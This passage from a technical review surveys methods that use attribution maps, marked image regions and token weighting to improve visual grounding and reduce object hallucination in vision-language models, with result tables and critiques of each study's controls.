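Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains come from regularisation: the extra loss stops the model from fitting the training data too closely. This mainly weakens the model's language prior, which helps on VQA-CPv2 because the test set reverses many of the training set's regularities.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of a certain type of question in training but only 20% in the test. A model that always answers "yes" would then score 80% in training and 20% in the test. If it lost this prior and guessed at random, it would score 50% on both, gaining 30 points on the test without using the image. The baselines scored 42.7% and 45.2% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they had plenty of room for such gains.

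VQAv2 has similar answer frequencies in training and validation, so the prior remains useful there. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell by 1.8 to 5.3 points in the table's experiments. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain from HINT on VQAv2, but they also trained on the ordinary task loss for questions without human maps. When Shrestha and colleagues did the same, they also found small gains.

They also argue that a model using the image properly would not lose accuracy on its training data. This is less convincing, because a model that learns to use the image better could also stop making guesses from the prior that were correct. The random-map control is much stronger evidence, since it changes only the regions.

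With HINT, human maps did preserve more accuracy on VQAv2 than random maps (61.3% compared with about 59.5%), but SCR showed no such advantage. Shrestha and colleagues also found that, with human maps, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. These rates were still lower than with the other maps. Human maps therefore moved the models' sensitivities towards relevant regions, but VQA-CPv2 accuracy did not depend on this shift.

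Shrestha and colleagues ran the random-region control only on question answering. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their HINT captioner with the original captioner, not with one trained on random regions. The HINT captioner gained slightly on the robust split and lost the same amount on the standard split. Forgetting would produce this pattern, because the robust split changes which objects appear together. The differences are too small to show whether forgetting caused them, and they do not directly measure hallucination.

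### VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, answered the criticism with a method that improves accuracy with human regions but not with random ones. VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) adds four terms to the task loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should give the right answer when only the marked regions remain.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its probability evenly over all answers when only unmarked regions remain.
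- **Alignment:** its attribution map should resemble the human scores, measured by cosine similarity.
- **Invariance:** unmarked regions should have attribution scores close to zero.

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives replace regions in the input, much like the masks in Equalizer, and need no attribution map. The alignment and invariance objectives do need one, and the final version of VisFIS computes it with simple gradients.

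Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact object masks, and on two datasets of photographs. They tested each model both on questions with answer frequencies similar to training ("same") and on questions with shifted frequencies ("shifted"). The accuracies (%) were:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, same / shifted | GQA, same / shifted | VQA-HAT, same / shifted |
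|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 71.37 / 36.80 | 51.82 / 31.80 | 37.53 / 28.76 |
| random regions removed during training | 71.72 / 39.08 | 51.59 / 31.65 | 37.99 / 29.34 |
| HINT | 71.32 / 37.96 | 51.38 / 31.99 | 36.93 / 27.38 |
| self-critical reasoning | 71.48 / 37.31 | 51.54 / 31.61 | 37.24 / 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 / 43.78 | 54.81 / 34.88 | 38.75 / 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 69.70 / 33.28 | 49.82 / 29.93 | 37.16 / 27.51 |

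HINT and self-critical reasoning did not clearly beat the baseline. This is consistent with the earlier results, at least for VQA-HAT, because Ying and colleagues left out the VQA-HAT yes/no questions, where both methods had gained most.

VisFIS improved results on both kinds of test, so forgetting the prior cannot fully explain its gains. The gains were smaller with LXMERT, a transformer pre-trained on images and text, at 0.5 points on CLEVR-XAI's same-frequency questions and 1.1 on the shifted ones.

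The random version's poor scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because with random regions the sufficiency term trains the model to answer questions when the evidence it needs may be missing, which is likely to do harm. A fairer baseline removes different random regions throughout training, and VisFIS still beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI's shifted questions.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the regions for one term at a time. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 43.78% to 36.70% for sufficiency, 39.58% for alignment and 41.87% for uncertainty, but rose slightly, to 44.20%, for invariance. The sufficiency term, which involves no explanation, thus depended most on the right regions. The alignment term still seems to contribute, because adding alignment and invariance to sufficiency and uncertainty raised accuracy from 41.54% to 43.78%, and the invariance term worked just as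 well with random regions.

Closer agreement with human scores does not explain the improvement, since the rank correlation between the model's map and those scores was 0.23 for VisFIS and 0.29 for the baseline. Ying and colleagues found that, across individual answers, similarity to the human scores predicted correctness only when the map was faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest affected the prediction as expected. Among faithful maps, answers were right about 90% of the time when the map closely matched the human scores and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. For unfaithful maps, similarity had almost no relation to accuracy.

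### Missing objects and misplaced cues

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier studies trained and tested these methods on faulty data. The UpDn model's only visual input is what the object detector found, so if the detector missed a cow, no loss could train the model to use it. In their experiments on GQA, a dataset with detailed object labels, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them.

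The cues were also imprecise. The usual procedure marks a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps the right location, regardless of how the detector labels the object. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also checked each object's name and attributes.

To correct both faults, they replaced the detector's feature vectors with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, plus its location. They then added missing objects and corrected wrong labels, but only in the training data. For testing, they picked out the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant, about a quarter of the total. UpDn's accuracies (%) on these questions, with shifted answer frequencies, were:

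| Loss | Uncorrected training data | Corrected data, cues by location | Corrected data, cues by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| task loss only | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| self-critical reasoning | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |
| attention alignment | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |

With uncorrected data, only VisFIS helped by more than a fraction of a point. With corrected data, all four methods helped, and more precise cues increased every gain. Comparing the two kinds of cue partly serves as a random-map control, because gains from regularisation alone should not depend on the cues' precision. For HINT and self-critical reasoning, though, precise cues added only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

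Correcting the training data raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any map loss, about four times what HINT then added. Reich and Schultz also found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose human maps HINT had originally used, and HINT lowered LXMERT's accuracy even with corrected data. Choosing from a list of named objects is easier than recognising objects from image features, so these gains may overstate what the losses can do for a captioner.

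In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether UpDn's answers to GQA's shifted questions depended on the relevant objects. The model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two-thirds of those answers did not depend on the relevant objects. Higher accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence of better grounding, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' criticism of VQA-CPv2.

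They built a stricter test by changing the object in the image data, for example from a cat to a dog, while keeping the question the same. UpDn's accuracy on the changed versions was 16.3% after ordinary training and 64.4% after training on corrected data, again without any loss term on its maps.

These replies show that marked regions can improve question answering when the marks are accurate and the model's input contains the relevant objects. They do not make the original evidence for HINT and self-critical reasoning any stronger. Most of the improvement comes from better input or from training on masked images, and a smaller part comes from matching explanations.

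### Concept masks for image classifiers

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) replaced human marks with automatic ones. They worked with image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, which give a picture a single label. A language model proposes visible features for each class, such as a long beak and wings for a bird. A segmentation model then finds those features in each training image, producing a mask S.

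The training loss compares the mask with a relevance map Φ, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

L_align = −0.5 · mean over S of log Φ − 1.2 · mean outside S of log(1 − Φ)

Unlike HINT's ranking loss, this formula sets a target for every location, 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. For a uniform map of 0.5, the loss would be 0.35 for the marked area and 0.83 for the background, so the weights emphasize suppressing the background more than strengthening the features.

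A second loss keeps the classifier's predictions stable by treating its most probable class as the correct answer. Elisha and colleagues found that without such a loss, the maps came to resemble the masks closely but accuracy dropped severely, so a model can learn to produce the desired map without learning to use the evidence. The second loss prevents this drop in accuracy, but it also reinforces any wrong prediction.

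Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. Elisha and colleagues report better accuracy on five tests with unusual images, such as sketches and objects in unfamiliar positions, and say the gains extended to classes left out of the fine-tuning. They also report that concept masks worked better than masks of the whole object. If so, the content of the masks matters, although random masks would be a stricter comparison.

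The paper names AttnLRP as its attribution method, but its published formula passes relevance back using attention weights alone. If the training code follows that formula, the explanations that the loss aligns with the marked regions are closer to attention rollout than to AttnLRP.

Automatic masks would reduce the work of marking regions by hand for a captioner, which needs a separate map for each object word. Some evidence suggests that the location of relevance matters in an LVLM, since Allouche and Keshet's edits to LLaVA-1.5-7B helped most when they raised relevance in the object's region. But those edits left the model's parameters unchanged and were tested on yes-or-no answers, not captions. A captioner would also need another way to learn from words for objects that aren't in the image, because a segmentation model cannot mark those objects.

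## Using attribution to weight tokens and select attention heads

Several LVLM training methods from 2025 and 2026 use attribution to decide which output tokens or attention heads receive the learning signal. They need no marked regions and leave the attribution map as it is.

### One reward for a whole answer

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm of this kind, the model writes several answers to the same question. Answer i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

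Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A number the model read off a diagram gets the same credit as the word "therefore" in the same answer. A lucky guess from the text also gets the same credit as a right answer based on the picture.

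Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, use visual dependency to divide the credit. Their method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO), adds these steps:

1. Run each finished answer through the model again with a damaged image, in which every 14 × 14 patch has a 50% chance of turning black.
2. Compute each token's visual dependency from the change in the model's predictions.
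3. Set a mask mᵢₜ to 1 for the 40% of tokens in the answer with the highest visual dependency, and to 0 for the others.
4. Average visual dependency over the answer to get S̄ᵢ, and convert it into a trajectory factor, using the lowest and highest averages in the batch:

   αᵢ = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · (S̄ᵢ − min S̄) ÷ (max S̄ − min S̄)

5. Train each token with the advantage mᵢₜ · αᵢ · Aᵢ.

β_min is 0.9, and β_max varies from batch to batch. Huang and colleagues present the factor as a way to favour answers that rely on the image. However, αᵢ also multiplies negative advantages, so a wrong answer that relied on the image receives a larger penalty than an equally wrong one that ignored it. The mask has a similar side effect. If the model reads a diagram correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, most of the penalty may fall on the tokens that describe the diagram.

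On eight benchmarks, mostly of maths and geometry, VPPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 57.5%. The model scored 38.3% before training and 55.0% after training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Token weighting thus added 2.5 points to the 16.7 gained from ordinary reinforcement learning. Using only the mask gave 57.1%, and using only the trajectory factor gave 56.3%.

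As a control, Huang and colleagues also trained on a random 40% of tokens. This gave 54.8%, no better than training on all tokens, so the choice of tokens mattered. Choosing the tokens the model was most uncertain about gave 56.0% at best. This improvement over random selection is about half the mask's, and the method doesn't require comparing images.

The control also weakens the paper's theoretical explanation that the mask reduces random variation in the training updates. The derivation assumes that all tokens contribute updates of about the same size. Under that assumption, a random 40% of tokens would reduce the variation just as much, yet it did not improve accuracy.

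### Softer weights in PGPO and PEAR

VPPO's mask discards 60% of the tokens completely. Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), which Ye and colleagues developed, keeps them all but gives them different weights. It measures visual dependency by removing the image, takes log(1 + Sₜ) to limit extreme values, and rescales the result so that the lowest token in the answer has uₜ = 0 and the highest uₜ = 1. The weight is

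ω = uₜ ÷ τ, if uₜ < τ

ω = 1 + β · (uₜ − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), if uₜ ≥ τ

With the chosen settings, τ = 0.4 and β = 2, a token with uₜ = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with uₜ = 0.7 gets 2. PGPO then divides all the weights by their average, so the total credit for the answer stays the same.

On the MathVerse benchmark, reducing the weight of low-dependency tokens helped Qwen2.5-VL-3B more than boosting high-dependency ones. Accuracy was 58.76% with uniform weights, 60.34% with the reduction alone, 59.04% with the boost alone and 62.06% with both. The method is sensitive to its settings, since raising τ to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 56.11%, below uniform weighting. Ye and colleagues compared the settings on benchmarks that are also included in their main results, so the scores for the version they chose are probably inflated.

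*PEAR* (2026) addresses a drawback of relying on visual dependency alone. Words such as "since" and "thus" depend little on the image, but they often mark the points where a line of reasoning could go another way. PEAR gives these tokens extra credit if the model was uncertain about them. With v as the rescaled visual dependency and h as the rescaled uncertainty, both from 0 to 1, the combined score is

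c = v + (1 − v) · e

where e = ((h − 0.5) ÷ 0.5)² if h is at least 0.5, and e = 0 otherwise. The token's weight is 1 + 1.2c, again divided by the average. For a token with v = 0.1 and h = 0.9, the uncertainty term raises the weight from 1.12 to 1.81 before that division.

The table compares each method's average accuracy (%) with that of uniform weighting. The papers use different sets of benchmarks, so only the gains within a row are comparable.

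| Method | Model | Uniform weights | Weighted tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| VPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.5 | 64.6 | 1.1 |
| PGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.84 | 46.00 | 2.16 |
| PGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.69 | 54.70 | 2.01 |
| PEAR | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.35 | 46.25 | 1.90 |
| PEAR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.60 | 52.70 | 2.10 |

The baseline is DAPO in every row except the last, which uses GRPO. In the PEAR experiments, DAPO ended at only 46.77% on the 7B model. Ye and colleagues saw DAPO's accuracy collapse late in training on the same model and used its best checkpoint from before the collapse, whereas *PEAR* reports final checkpoints. Comparing PEAR with the collapsed model would make its gain look almost three times as large.

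These gains come from questions with a checkable final answer, mostly about diagrams, and there is little evidence that the methods reduce invented objects. On POPE, PEAR's F1 was slightly lower than GRPO's for both model sizes (86.10% against 86.80% for the 7B model and 86.57% for the 3B model). Ye and colleagues found that invented words in captions had lower average visual dependency than truthful ones, but they trained PGPO on reasoning questions, not captions.

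### Following evidence through earlier words

All three methods rely on visual dependency, which misses image evidence that reaches a token through the words the model has already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, an attribution method that follows evidence through those words.

VTRACE first builds a matrix W, in which Wᵢⱼ scores the direct contribution of token i to a later token j through the attention modules. It then adds up the contributions along all paths:

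R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

Each power of W covers paths with one more step, and γ sets how much the longer paths count. Suppose a patch of snow contributes 0.1 directly to "snowboard" and 0.8 to "slope", and "slope" contributes 0.5 to "snowboard". With γ = 1 and no other paths, the patch's total contribution to "snowboard" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution and second when VTRACE counted all paths.

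Finally, VTRACE rescales the image scores relative to the prompt scores, using the drop in the response's log-probability when it masks the image, the prompt or both. Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, the tokens that VTRACE ranked highest affected the response more than those chosen by seven other methods, including AttnLRP.

Yuan and colleagues then used the scores to divide credit among tokens in GRPO. Qwen3-VL-4B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.99% with uniform weights to 65.27%. Results improved on six benchmarks and fell slightly on two. The largest gains were on tests of university-level knowledge and maths (3.1 and 3.0 points), while the gain on HallusionBench, the test most closely related to hallucination, was 0.5 points. Yuan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It compares their method with uniform weighting, so it does not show whether simpler scores,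 such as visual dependency, would have worked as well.

### Training on image-negative tokens

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, fine-tuned LVLMs on reference responses and measured hallucination in captions. They compare the probability of each reference token given the real image with its probability given an image that is almost entirely noise:

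d(wₜ) = [p(wₜ | image) − p(wₜ | noise)] ÷ max[p(wₜ | image), p(wₜ | noise)]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words. The score runs from −1 to 1. Tokens at or above 0.25 are image-positive, those below −0.25 are image-negative, and the rest are image-invariant. To emphasise image-negative tokens, the method sets w to −d if d is negative and to 0 otherwise, then multiplies each token's loss by

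T · exp(0.5 · wₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(0.5 · wₛ)

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The average weight is 1. Because w can't exceed 1, the most image-negative token counts at most 1.65 times as much as an image-positive one, so the emphasis is mild. The reweighting starts halfway through training, when the model can judge the image better. Shen and colleagues also trained the opposite version, which emphasises image-positive tokens.

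Each cell below gives CHAIR-S followed by coverage, both in per cent:

| Model and training examples | Ordinary training | Image-positive emphasis | Image-negative emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 | 54.2 / 78.3 | 56.8 / 78.6 | 51.2 / 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 | 57.0 / 78.7 | 52.2 / 79.3 | 48.8 / 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 | 54.6 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 77.8 | 51.0 / 76.6 |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 | 51.0 / 76.3 | 52.8 / 79.1 | 47.8 / 74.4 |
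| Bunny-8B, 71,000 | 44.4 / 74.4 | 44.0 / 75.9 | 40.4 / 73.5 |

Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR-S in all five settings, by 4.4 points on average, and lowered coverage in four of them. Caption length stayed almost the same except in the second row, where it fell from about 105 words to 100. The CHAIR-S scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each was measured on 500 captions and has a standard error of about two points. Any one of the smaller differences could be chance, although all of them are reductions.

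Shen and colleagues conclude that emphasising image-positive tokens increases both coverage and hallucination. Coverage rose in all five settings, but CHAIR-S rose in only two and fell in three.

### Image-dependent and image-negative tokens

VPPO improves results by training on tokens that depend on the image, while Shen and colleagues reduce hallucination by emphasising tokens that the image makes less likely. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the measures differ. Visual dependency has no sign. PEAR estimates it from the single token that the model wrote:

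v = r − log r − 1, where r = p(token without the image) ÷ p(token with the image)

Averaged over all the words the model might write, v equals the KL divergence. For an individual token, it can be high because the image supports the word or because the image opposes it:

| Probability with the image | Probability without it | Shen and colleagues' d | PEAR's v, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
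| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The word that the image makes less likely has the highest visual dependency of the three, so a mask like VPPO's can include image-negative tokens as well as image-positive ones.

The tokens also come from different sources. In reinforcement learning, the model writes them itself, and training makes them more or less likely depending on whether the final answer passes a check. Shen and colleagues use tokens from reference responses, and training makes all of those more likely. In their method, an image-negative token is a word in the reference that the image currently makes less likely. If the model mistakes a yellow frisbee for a banana, the image may make "frisbee" less likely than noise would, so the extra weight would help correct the mistake.

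Such corrections are probably not the main reason for the lower CHAIR-S, because Shen and colleagues found that image-negative tokens in generated captions were more often words that don't name objects. Emphasising these tokens takes weight away from object words, so the model may simply learn to list fewer details. The lower coverage fits this explanation, as does their finding that removing some training examples with high visual dependence also reduced hallucination. Those examples may contain invented details themselves, and a model that imitates them more closely would learn to invent more.

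### Different weights for rewards and penalties

A description with one invented object is usually right about most other things, so a uniform penalty also discourages the correct words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, address this by dividing penalties differently from rewards. They trained three small LVLMs on 10,000 photographs with object labels and reference captions. For each photograph, the model writes eight descriptions, and training continues as follows:

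1. Give each description an overall reward. It depends on how few objects the description invents, how much it covers compared with the original model's description, and whether it is long and varied enough.
2. Convert this reward into an advantage, as in GRPO, and compute a second advantage from the invented objects alone.
3. Run the description through the model again with the object labels and reference captions added to the prompt. For each token, divide its new probability by its old one.
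4. Limit this ratio to between 1/3 and 3, take its logarithm, and subtract the average over the description. Call the result aₜ.
5. If both advantages are positive, multiply the token's overall advantage by exp(aₜ). If both are negative, multiply it by exp(−aₜ). If their signs differ, leave it unchanged.

If aₜ is 0.69 for "broccoli" and −0.69 for a "fork" that isn't in the image, then in a rewarded description "broccoli" gets a weight of 2 and "fork" gets 0.5. In a penalised description the weights swap, so most of the penalty falls on "fork". The condition in step 5 is for descriptions that are penalised for leaving things out, where it would make no sense to penalise the least supported words most.

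In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for question answering. They give more of the reward to tokens that depend on both the image and the question, but keep penalties uniform so that they apply to every part of a bad answer. Uniform penalties are safer when the token scores are unreliable, and their method has no labels to check the scores against.

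SARGO's ratio measures whether a token agrees with the labels and captions. It is not an attribution to the image, because the model receives the image in both runs. The ratio can therefore detect the "banana" error, which an image attribution map would miss, but SARGO requires annotated photographs for training.

The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent, include scores on AMBER, a second benchmark of image descriptions:

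| Training | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.0 | 10.3 | 75.7 | 8.0 | 74.2 |
| GRPO, same reward, uniform weights | 45.3 | 10.3 | 75.3 | 7.2 | 71.5 |
| GRPO plus imitation of the model that sees the annotations | 54.3 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 9.6 | 73.5 |
| SARGO | 34.7 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 76.2 |

The uniform version uses the same reward, so the token weights account for the further fall in CHAIR-S from 45.3% to 34.7%. The weights also draw on the reference captions, which the reward does not use, but this extra information can't fully explain the fall, because the third version had it too and did worse than uniform weighting on every hallucination score.

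The reward contains almost the same quantities as CHAIR, so the training partly optimized for a low CHAIR score. In a separate check, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 34.5% of the original model's sentences, 25.2% after uniform GRPO and 13.7% after SARGO, which suggests that the improvement is not limited to CHAIR's list of objects. SARGO also had the lowest CHAIR score and highest coverage on AMBER for the other two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-4B. Of these token-weighting methods, SARGO provides the best evidence that training can reduce a captioner's hallucinations without reducing its coverage.

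### Fine-tuning selected attention heads

Attribution can also identify which parts of a model to change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention* (2025), Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads that promote invented words. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, describe this approach as causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given component. The heads Yang and colleagues found were in the middle and deeper layers and attended too much to text. The team then fine-tuned those heads and, separately, adjusted them during generation. Guo and colleagues instead attributed the language prior to feed-forward modules.

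Sandhu and colleagues used a similar strategy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads in its language model:

1. Caption 200 MSCOCO images and label each object word as correct or invented.
2. Rank the heads by how much less they attend to the image around invented words than around correct ones.
3. Switch off heads one at a time, including some that ranked low, and measure how the log-probability of the invented words changes. Keep the 32 heads with the largest effect.
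4. Attach small trainable matrices, known as a LoRA adapter, and restrict their updates to the selected heads.
5. Train the adapter to prefer a human caption to the model's own caption containing an invented object.

On 400 other images, the adapter lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 26.5% and CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 10.4%. Average caption length also fell from 61.1 words to 27.6. Human MSCOCO captions are much shorter than LLaVA's, so the adapter learned to write shorter captions as well as to avoid invented objects. With an added penalty on object words during generation, CHAIR-S fell to 23.0%, but coverage was down from 78% to 70%.

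To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, the random-head adapter scored 40.0% on CHAIR-S, about the same as the original model, while the adapter on the selected heads scored 10.0%. The selected heads clearly had more influence than random ones, but the control does not show what they influence. If they mainly affect when a caption ends, training them on short captions would lower CHAIR without improving the use of the image. The paper also doesn't explain why the selected-head adapter scored 10.0% on these images and 26.5% on the main test.

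Tests that capped the number of generated tokens allow a rough comparison at similar caption lengths. With a cap of 128 tokens, the adapter wrote 45.0 words on average and scored 22.3% on CHAIR-S and 9.5% on CHAIR-I. With a cap of 64, the original model wrote 49.5 words and scored 28.0% and 10.7%. These differences of 5.8 and 1.2 points are much smaller than those in the main test (10.5 and 5.2 points), so shorter captions probably explain much of the improvement there.

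Even this comparison is uncertain. If the model always takes the most probable token, a higher limit can only lengthen a caption, yet the adapter's CHAIR-S fell from 26.5% to 22.3% when the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens, so the runs must have differed in some other way. A cleaner test would train the adapter on pairs of correct and incorrect captions of the same length, so that it could not learn to prefer the correct caption merely for being shorter.

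## Correcting the model while it writes the caption

Attribution can also guide a model while it generates a caption. The methods in this section leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust its internal calculations or its choice of words. They need no training captions or marked regions, but they have no reference caption to show which word is right. Allouche and Keshet's LIME adjusts the model until AttnLRP assigns more relevance to the image. Several methods that need less computation use attention or gradients instead of AttnLRP.

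### How LIME edits a prediction

A transformer stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. LIME adds temporary adjustments, ΔK and ΔV, to these keys and values in every layer. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally to get the next-word probabilities, p.
2. Use AttnLRP to divide the logit of the chosen token among all the image and text tokens.
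3. Change ΔK and ΔV slightly to raise the image tokens' relevance while keeping the prediction close to p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The main experiments used seven rounds.
5. Write the token, reset ΔK and ΔV to zero, and move on to the next one.

With N image tokens, the adjustments minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log sᵢ + λ · KL(p_Δ ‖ p)

sᵢ = exp(Φᵢ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(Φₖ/τ)

Here i runs over the image tokens, k runs over all tokens, Φ is relevance, and p_Δ is the prediction with the adjustments in place. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, λ and τ were both 0.1. AttnLRP computes Φ with a backward pass, which already uses derivatives. LIME must differentiate that pass to compute how changing a key would affect Φ, so it needs second-order derivatives.

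The objective does not identify the right word. The KL term penalizes every change to the prediction, including a change from "fork" to the name of something in the picture. When LIME corrects a hallucinated word, it does so as a side effect of giving the image more influence.

The relevance term also treats all image tokens alike. Take an invented case with one image patch showing a dog, one showing background, and a single text token. The total relevance is 0.4 in each row:

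| Dog patch | Background patch | Text | Relevance term of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.76 |

The loss falls when relevance moves from the text to the image, but it is lowest when the dog and the background share that relevance equally. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a similar objection to methods that boost attention to the whole image, since they also boost attention to irrelevant regions. Its method favours image tokens that are similar to the text.

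In practice, LIME concentrated relevance instead of spreading it. On 100 questions about visible objects, the part of the image's relevance that fell inside the object's box rose from 0.27 to 0.35, nearly matching the 0.37 that Allouche and Keshet reached by targeting the box directly. They explain this with an approximation for a single step:

δΦ ≈ (1/λ) · J F⁺ Jᵀ g

The vector g is the change in relevance that the loss favours, and J describes how relevance responds to the adjustments. F describes how strongly each adjustment alters the prediction, and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. Relevance therefore grows mainly where the model is already sensitive. That helps if the model is sensitive to the right object, but a model that mislabels a frisbee as a banana may be just as sensitive to the frisbee.

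### Results and cost of LIME

Allouche and Keshet tested captions of up to 150 tokens for 500 MSCOCO images. The POPE accuracy in the table, also measured on MSCOCO, is the average over the three ways of choosing absent objects. All scores are percentages, shown without and with LIME.

| Model | POPE accuracy | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.83 → 87.89 | 52.0 → 42.7 | 15.8 → 13.0 | 75.2 → 72.0 |
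| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.70 → 87.25 | 46.0 → 44.5 | 12.5 → 12.0 | 64.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.34 → 86.40 | 25.6 → 21.2 | 9.1 → 8.2 | 55.1 → 56.5 |

With only 500 captions, the 1.5-point change in CHAIR-S for Qwen-VL-Chat could be due to chance. The drop in CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5-7B is too large to be chance, but coverage also fell, so part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is more encouraging, because it hallucinated less and its coverage rose slightly.

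Allouche and Keshet's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B don't support their claim that LIME balances accuracy and coverage better than rival methods. MemVR, an earlier method that edits the model's hidden representations, had the same CHAIR-I as LIME, 13.0%, with coverage of 80.8%. LIME's CHAIR-S was 3.9 points lower than MemVR's, but its coverage was 8.8 points lower.

There is little evidence on how LIME affects caption quality. On HallusionBench, which includes questions about charts, maps and visual illusions, accuracy per question rose from 8.13% to 9.85% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 16.40% to 18.61% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so LIME did not damage this kind of reasoning. But Allouche and Keshet report neither CIDEr nor any other fluency score for the captions. One of their sample captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LIME contains the phrase "creating the foreground elements stand more prominent". The unedited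 model's samples also contain errors, such as repeated words, so a few examples are not enough to tell whether LIME affects fluency.

The ablations used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects. Adjusting either the keys or the values improved accuracy, and adjusting both worked best. Intermediate values of λ did better than very small or very large ones. LIME was most accurate when it edited every layer, and editing only the early layers helped more than editing only the middle or late ones. Accuracy rose from 83.49% to 88.78% with five rounds of adjustment and to 90.27% with seven. These questions also count towards the main POPE result, so the chosen settings may fit the test slightly too well.

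Seven rounds slowed LLaVA-1.5-7B from 3.02 to 0.32 tokens per second and raised peak memory from 26.2 to 34.8 gigabytes. At those speeds, a 100-token caption would take more than five minutes instead of about half a minute, though the timings probably come from short POPE answers. Generation with five rounds was still 6.7 times slower than normal. MemVR scored 88.5% on the same questions, almost as much as LIME with five rounds, and took 4% longer than the unedited model.

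In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also correct the stored keys and values, but use saliency to decide which visual features to preserve. They report less hallucination with very little added time.

### Saliency towards earlier words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, measure how strongly a candidate word depends on the text before it, not on the image. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and discard the sign:

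S = |A ⊙ ∂L/∂A|

They then rescale the result and average it over the earlier output words and a chosen set of layers. Because the formula drops the sign, an earlier word that counts against the candidate raises the candidate's saliency as much as one that supports it.

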